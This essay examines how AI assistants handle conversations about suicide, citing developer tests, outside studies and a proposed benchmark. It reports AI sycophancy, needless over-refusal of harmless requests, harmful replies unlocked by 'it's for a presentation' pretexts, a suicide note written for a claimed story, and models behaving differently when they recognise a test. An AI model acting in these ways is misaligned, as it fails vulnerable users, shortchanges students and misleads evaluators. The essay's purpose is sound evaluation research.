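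In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had further trained its models to recognize danger that builds up gradually. In its tests, safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations. When the warning signs were in an earlier chat, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39%. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how many replies still failed. OpenAI also found that carrying safety notes between chats made no meaningful difference to users' preferences in everyday conversations. Most everyday conversations are not about suicide, so this result is weak evidence about whether students of Stoicism receive more unnecessary crisis replies.

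### Warmth and pushback

People in distress need an assistant that is both kind and willing to disagree, but training for one can weaken the other. Anthropic tested whether newer Claude models would correct course by having them continue real conversations between users and older Claude models. The newer model reads the older replies as its own, so it has to depart from what it appears to have said. In conversations where the older model may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

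Anthropic had not selected conversations with bad replies, so some presumably needed no correction, and these figures don't mean that Opus 4.5 failed the other 90% of the time. Opus 4.5 also did far better on a similar test with conversations about suicide and self-harm. The difference between the models is still informative because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

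Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) reported a similar trade-off in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They fine-tuned five models on friendlier versions of existing answers, then asked questions with checkable answers, including medical ones. The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. The warmer models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Three of the five models also went through the same training with cold, direct answers and mostly did no worse than before, so warmth was probably responsible.

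A user who writes that nothing will ever get better is expressing both sadness and a doubtful belief, the combination that the warm models handled worst. The experiment didn't include beliefs like this one, and nobody can look up the answer. But a model that tends to agree with sad users that the Earth is flat seems unlikely to question their belief that nothing will get better.

Warmth need not have this effect if training also rewards disagreement. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% where they did not. Anthropic built artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back in the same ways. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written values. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6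 in relationship guidance, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training, because the models also differed in other ways.

In a long conversation that drifts toward despair, each time the model agrees with the user, it becomes more likely to agree again. OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer, so a model that mentions a helpline at first may later give an answer that breaks its rules. Training a model only on how to respond when a user first discloses suicidal thoughts would do little to fix this problem.

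A developer should also train on conversations that have already gone wrong. In one, the assistant might have spent forty messages agreeing with a user that everything Marcus Aurelius valued is an illusion, before the user says that they see no reason to go on. The highest score should go to a reply that stays kind, admits that the assistant agreed too readily, and questions the user's conclusion. The graders should score kindness and disagreement separately and multiply the scores, so that a reply needs both to earn a high reward. A matching conversation would have the same forty messages, but with a student who had asked for help preparing the bleakest side of a class debate. In that case, the assistant should keep helping and not apologize for having agreed.

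## Testing whether the behavior holds

Training on contrasting conversations is meant to teach a model to respond differently to a student of Seneca and a person in despair. To find out whether it does so in conversations outside its training data, a developer has to measure two error rates. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe requests that the model refuses or deflects. The missed-risk rate is the share of conversations with signs of danger in which the model gives a harmful reply or ignores the distress.

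The two rates should be reported together, because it is easy to bring either one close to zero by letting the other rise. A model that answers every question about suicide with a helpline number will rarely miss a risk, and a model that treats everyone as a student will never over-refuse. A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. In the earlier example, where 200 of 10,000 askers were in danger, the model that treats everyone as a student would be right 98% of the time even though it missed all 200.

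### What developers report

The two rates can change independently. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide worse than earlier models did, but still very rarely refused harmless requests. It also reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but that some of its replies about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

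OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on mental health conversations in which an adversarial simulated user tries to draw out a bad reply. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), adds a benchmark called MentalHealthBench.

Anthropic's results for its Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025, show how much the type of test matters. Anthropic has since replaced these models several times, so the figures don't describe what Claude does today. The table gives Anthropic's percentages, with the older Opus 4.1 for comparison.

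| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply to one message with clear risk | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Appropriate behavior over several turns | 56 | 78 | 86 | Not given |
| Appropriate reply when continuing a real troubled conversation | 36 | 73 | 91 | Not given |

Opus 4.1 did almost as well as its successors on single messages, but over several turns it failed 44% of the time, compared with 14% for Opus 4.5. Testing only single messages would have hidden most of that difference and made Opus 4.5 look about ten times more reliable than it was in longer conversations.

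The last test, like Anthropic's test of correcting course, had each model continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun, sometimes badly. The 91% therefore measures how well Opus 4.5 recovered from older models' mistakes. It doesn't show how often conversations would go wrong if Opus 4.5 handled them from the start.

These figures don't cover most of what a philosophy teacher would want to know. Anthropic also wrote ambiguous test messages, including research questions, fiction and indirect expressions of distress, but published no separate score for them alongside these results. A question about Seneca from someone who has just sounded hopeless would belong in that group. The harmless requests covered topics such as suicide prevention research, so the 0.075% refusal rate (3 in 4,000) may not apply to a request for the best argument in favor of suicide. In longer conversations,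 a reply could fail by refusing too much or by sharing too much, and the 14% figure doesn't show which error was more common.

OpenAI's main measure for sensitive conversations in October 2025 had a different gap. A language model graded each reply "not_unsafe" if it contained nothing that OpenAI prohibits, so a reply that only refused a student's question about Camus would have counted as a success.

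### What outside researchers found

Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND published a comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 2025. Thirteen clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions about suicide, and the researchers put every question to each chatbot 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and none of the three chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk question. For questions between those extremes, the chatbots' answers did not closely follow the clinicians' ratings. Gemini often declined to answer even harmless questions, such as requests for statistics.

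*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff et al., 2026) reran a published 30-question test of this kind on newer models and on Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The table shows the average percentage of direct answers at four of the five risk levels.

| Model | Very low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
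| GPT-5 | 100 | 61.9 | 33.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 68.7 | 78.8 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 66.1 | 56.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5 | 12.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.8 | 15.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 63.0 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Ash | 5.3 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 |

Ash looks safest in the two right-hand columns and least useful in the first, where it gave a direct answer about one time in twenty. That may be reasonable for a product people open because they are struggling, but it would be of little use to a student. GPT-5.1 has the opposite problem, since it answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. Directness is only a rough measure, because a direct answer to a risky question can be careful and an indirect answer to a harmless one can be informative.

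Stamatis and colleagues also tested requests for potentially harmful content in which the user said it was for a presentation. With this explanation, Ash's rate of harmful replies about suicide and self-harm rose from 0.4% to 10.0% and Kimi K2's from 12.7% to 58.1%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 29.0% to 23.0%. An academic excuse evidently had far too much effect on several models. A test of how models discuss philosophy has to include such excuses, because most people who give them really are students.

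Every model scored close to 100% on two other sets of test prompts, one of which used several turns to try to extract dangerous information. These tests can no longer help anyone choose between current models, but they can still show if a future model gets worse.

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) tested longer conversations in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They recruited 43 therapists and trainees to role-play five fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, a model whose code and training data are public. Each client had seven things to disclose in random order, such as hopelessness, a stressful event or an earlier suicide attempt. The participants put each disclosure into their own words and rated the model's reply before writing the next message. They recorded whether each reply named the danger, showed concern, encouraged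 the client to reach out, gave a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking.

Across 829 rated replies, OLMo became less likely to invite further conversation as the client disclosed more. It also often failed to acknowledge what the client had just said. This is the opposite of good clinical practice, and a person who had finally said something difficult could easily feel dismissed.

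The cause of this pattern is less clear, because every message added one disclosure and so the conversation grew longer as the signs of risk accumulated. OLMo might offer fewer invitations in any long conversation, including one about the history of Stoicism. Seven neutral messages from a comparison client would have helped to separate the effect of length from the effect of risk. Judd and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of disclosure.

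Researchers who test a finished product find problems that testing the model alone would miss. In January and February, testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* of Claude (2026) created accounts to represent teenagers, although Claude is only for adults. They rated the overall risk as moderate. Within a single conversation, Claude responded strongly to signs of crisis and remembered them when a later question seemed innocent. When a tester said nothing gave them joy, Claude connected this with earlier distress, asked directly about self-harm, and asked whether they had talked to a parent or doctor.

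That protection often did not carry over to a new chat, even with Claude's memory switched on. Claude refused to give dangerous information to some testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, then gave it to them in the next chat. Claude also wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester said it was for a story. Examples like these show that a failure can happen, but not how often.

### Twenty thousand real conversations

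Stamatis and colleagues tried to measure how often failures happen by examining past conversations between Ash and its users. They randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A judge model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but Ash's own safety classifier did not.

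The clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of the conversations the classifier missed. Ash had still provided crisis resources in 77 of them, because the model that writes its replies detected the risk. The other three involved self-harm without clear suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues give the failure rate as 3 in 800, or 0.38%, but the 800 are all the conversations the judge flagged, including 264 in which clinicians found no risk. Among the 80 confirmed conversations, the failure rate was 3.75%.

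Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had provided resources in all six. The researchers conclude with 95% confidence that failures occur in fewer than 0.5% of conversations.

That result is weaker than it sounds because only 1% of the conversations involved any risk. A system that failed in nearly half of those conversations could still fail in fewer than 0.5% of all conversations. Six successes out of six are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% among people at risk. The study also counted any conversation that contained crisis resources as a success, even if the rest of the reply was clumsy.

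It remains the most useful of these studies for seeing how people really talk. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's classifier did not flag the messages. A researcher writing test prompts would be unlikely to think of such a code.

### What a test without failures can prove

The 0.5% figure comes from a simple rule. If a model fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

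(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is probably below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

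Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not negligible for a product with a billion users. If each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate had one conversation about suicide, 120 of them would receive a bad reply every week.

The hard part of testing is getting independent results. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 replies, but a model that mishandles a question once will tend to mishandle it again. GPT-5.1 answered the very-high-risk questions directly 13.7% of the time, almost entirely because of one question out of six, which it answered directly 81% of the time. Without that question, its rate would have been about 0.2%.

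For repeated prompts, statisticians estimate how many independent trials the replies are worth. With *k* prompts, *m* replies to each, and a correlation of *r* between replies to the same prompt, the number is roughly:

*k* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, those 3,000 replies give about as much information as 59 independent ones. A developer making claims about rare failures therefore needs thousands of different conversations, not more repeats of the same ones. The result applies only to the version tested and to conversations like those in the test, so the developer has to run the test again after any update to the model or its system prompt.

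### Simulated users, judges and clinicians

Developers can't ask people in crisis to have 30,000 test conversations, so they use language models to play the user. In an audit for sycophancy, Anthropic had one Claude model act out a scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model being tested. Another model graded the transcript, and people checked some of the grades. The Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy. Yet Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the real conversations that Anthropic had it continue. The two tests measure different things, but a model that does well with simulated users may still do poorly with real ones.

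Stamatis and colleagues note that simulated users tend to be too agreeable and to sound unrealistic. They may also make their distress too obvious. A simulated user in despair who is instructed to reveal suicidal thoughts by the tenth message will do so, whereas a real person may hint, make a joke and go back to discussing Epictetus. Having therapists write the messages, as Judd and colleagues did, helps, but a therapist is still guessing what a client would type when alone.

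Judge models can raise false alarms and miss real failures. The judge in the Ash study wrongly flagged 5 of the 594 conversations without risk, a false alarm rate of 0.84%. At that rate, a judge grading 30,000 replies from an assistant that fails once in 10,000 would raise about 250 false alarms, compared with three real failures. This is tolerable because clinicians can read 250 replies.

Failures that the judge misses do more damage, since nobody reviews them. The same judge caught all six risky conversations, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. At that sensitivity, finding no failures in 30,000 trials shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.9 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 10,000. Clinicians should therefore also read a random sample of the replies the judge passed. Because real failures are so rare, the sample has to be large or include bad replies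 planted on purpose.

Clinicians also disagree, more about replies than about users. In the Ash study, they agreed 97% of the time on whether a conversation involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, while OpenAI's clinicians agreed on only about three in four replies. Judd and colleagues reanalyzed ratings from an earlier study with the same five criteria. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest, at 0.82, on whether a reply gave a specific resource, and lowest, at 0.64, on whether it named the danger. A developer who wants consistent grades will be tempted to count helpline numbers, because graders agree most about those.

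The criteria sometimes conflict. Judd and colleagues treat an invitation to keep talking as part of a good reply. Common Sense Media criticizes Claude for asking follow-up questions when a teenager in distress should be directed to human help. Both views are defensible, partly because they concern different users. But a reply that ends with a question could pass one test and fail the other, so a benchmark has to state which users it covers.

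A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's reporting on its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, examining the model's internal workings suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure was 32% for Opus 5. The audits covered many kinds of behavior, so the share for conversations about suicide could differ. The main criticism is that Anthropic didn't report whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

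Tests about suicide are probably easy to recognize, since few real users state their age, diagnosis and intentions in one paragraph. Developers can make test messages more like real ones and compare the results with real conversations. In 2025, OpenAI ran offline tests, mostly on very long conversations that already contained bad replies from older models, and also estimated how common problems were in live conversations. If a model did well on the difficult tests and badly in ordinary use, its developer would have reason to suspect that it had recognized the tests.

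### A test for philosophical conversations

All these tests concern people who need help or requests that could be dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a public benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped build, partly because most earlier tests focused on emergencies. It covers a broader range of conversations, but the examples in the announcement are relationships, everyday stress, difficult decisions and supporting someone else. A benchmark for philosophical discussion of suicide would also have to check whether the assistant gets the philosophy right.

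The test could begin with 300 questions about Stoic, existentialist, religious and bioethical arguments. Each would appear in four conversations (1,200 in total): one with a student, one with no background about the user, one with an ambiguous remark such as "nothing matters", and one with a clear disclosure of suicidal thoughts. As in training, some conversations should break the obvious pattern, so that a model can't pass by reacting to the word "essay".

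The test would pair the student's conversation with the disclosure, and a model would pass only if it handled both well. A model that always refused or always lectured would pass no pairs. One that handled 95% of the student conversations and 95% of the disclosures well would pass about 90% of the pairs if its errors were unrelated. The report should still give the two error rates separately, along with the results for the ambiguous remarks, where the right reply is usually a gentle question rather than a refusal.

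A second set would turn the forty-message training conversations into a test. In half of them, a user who starts by discussing Marcus Aurelius gradually begins to talk about ending their own life. In the other half, an equally gloomy debater never becomes personal. The writers would mark the message at which a careful reader should notice the change. Graders could count how many replies the assistant takes to respond to it, and how often it interrupts the debater needlessly. The debates also supply the comparison missing from the OLMo study, because they grow longer without becoming more dangerous. Some versions should place the disclosure in an earlier chat, where Common Sense Media found Claude weakest.

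Philosophers would grade the explanations without knowing the clinicians' judgments. For the student, they would check that the assistant attributes each view correctly, states its conditions and gives a serious objection. After a disclosure, they would check only for false statements, because a short answer may be right. An assistant would lose marks for falsely telling a despairing user that Seneca opposed suicide, even though a clinician might welcome the sentence.

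Two clinicians would grade the safety of each reply, and a third would settle disagreements. The results should include how often the third was needed. As with the training rewards, a high mark for philosophy could not make up for a low one for safety, and any reply with practical information about suicide would fail outright.

The amount of rating required is manageable. In the OLMo study, each therapist rated about 19 replies in a session of roughly 90 minutes while also writing the messages. At that pace, rating each of the 1,200 conversations twice would take about 125 sessions, plus extra time for the long conversations. If none of the 300 disclosures led to a serious failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would require a judge model to do most of the grading.

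The organizers should publish some of the conversations so that others can criticize them, and keep the rest private so that developers can't train on them. They should test each assistant with the system prompt and classifiers it has in normal use, and again without them. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, so a result from one setting may not carry over to the other.

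Such a test would still reflect its writers' opinions. When clinicians disagree about whether the assistant should keep discussing Camus, the organizers could report those conversations separately, so that a university or hospital would at least know how the assistant handles them.

### Scores and deaths

A perfect score on this test would not show that fewer people die by suicide. Graders see the assistant's reply but not what the person does next. Someone may get an excellent reply that suggests calling a friend and never call, or may have decided to call before asking. Many people in danger will not tell an assistant. Clinicians can also agree on a standard that turns out to be wrong, since few studies have tested which chatbot replies help.

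To find out whether better replies prevent deaths, researchers would have to compare people who used different versions of an assistant. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who disclose suicidal thoughts to it would otherwise die by suicide within a year, and that the better version prevents a tenth of those deaths. Researchers would need about 1.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company has that many users, but it would also have to match their private conversations to death records, which many users would refuse to allow.
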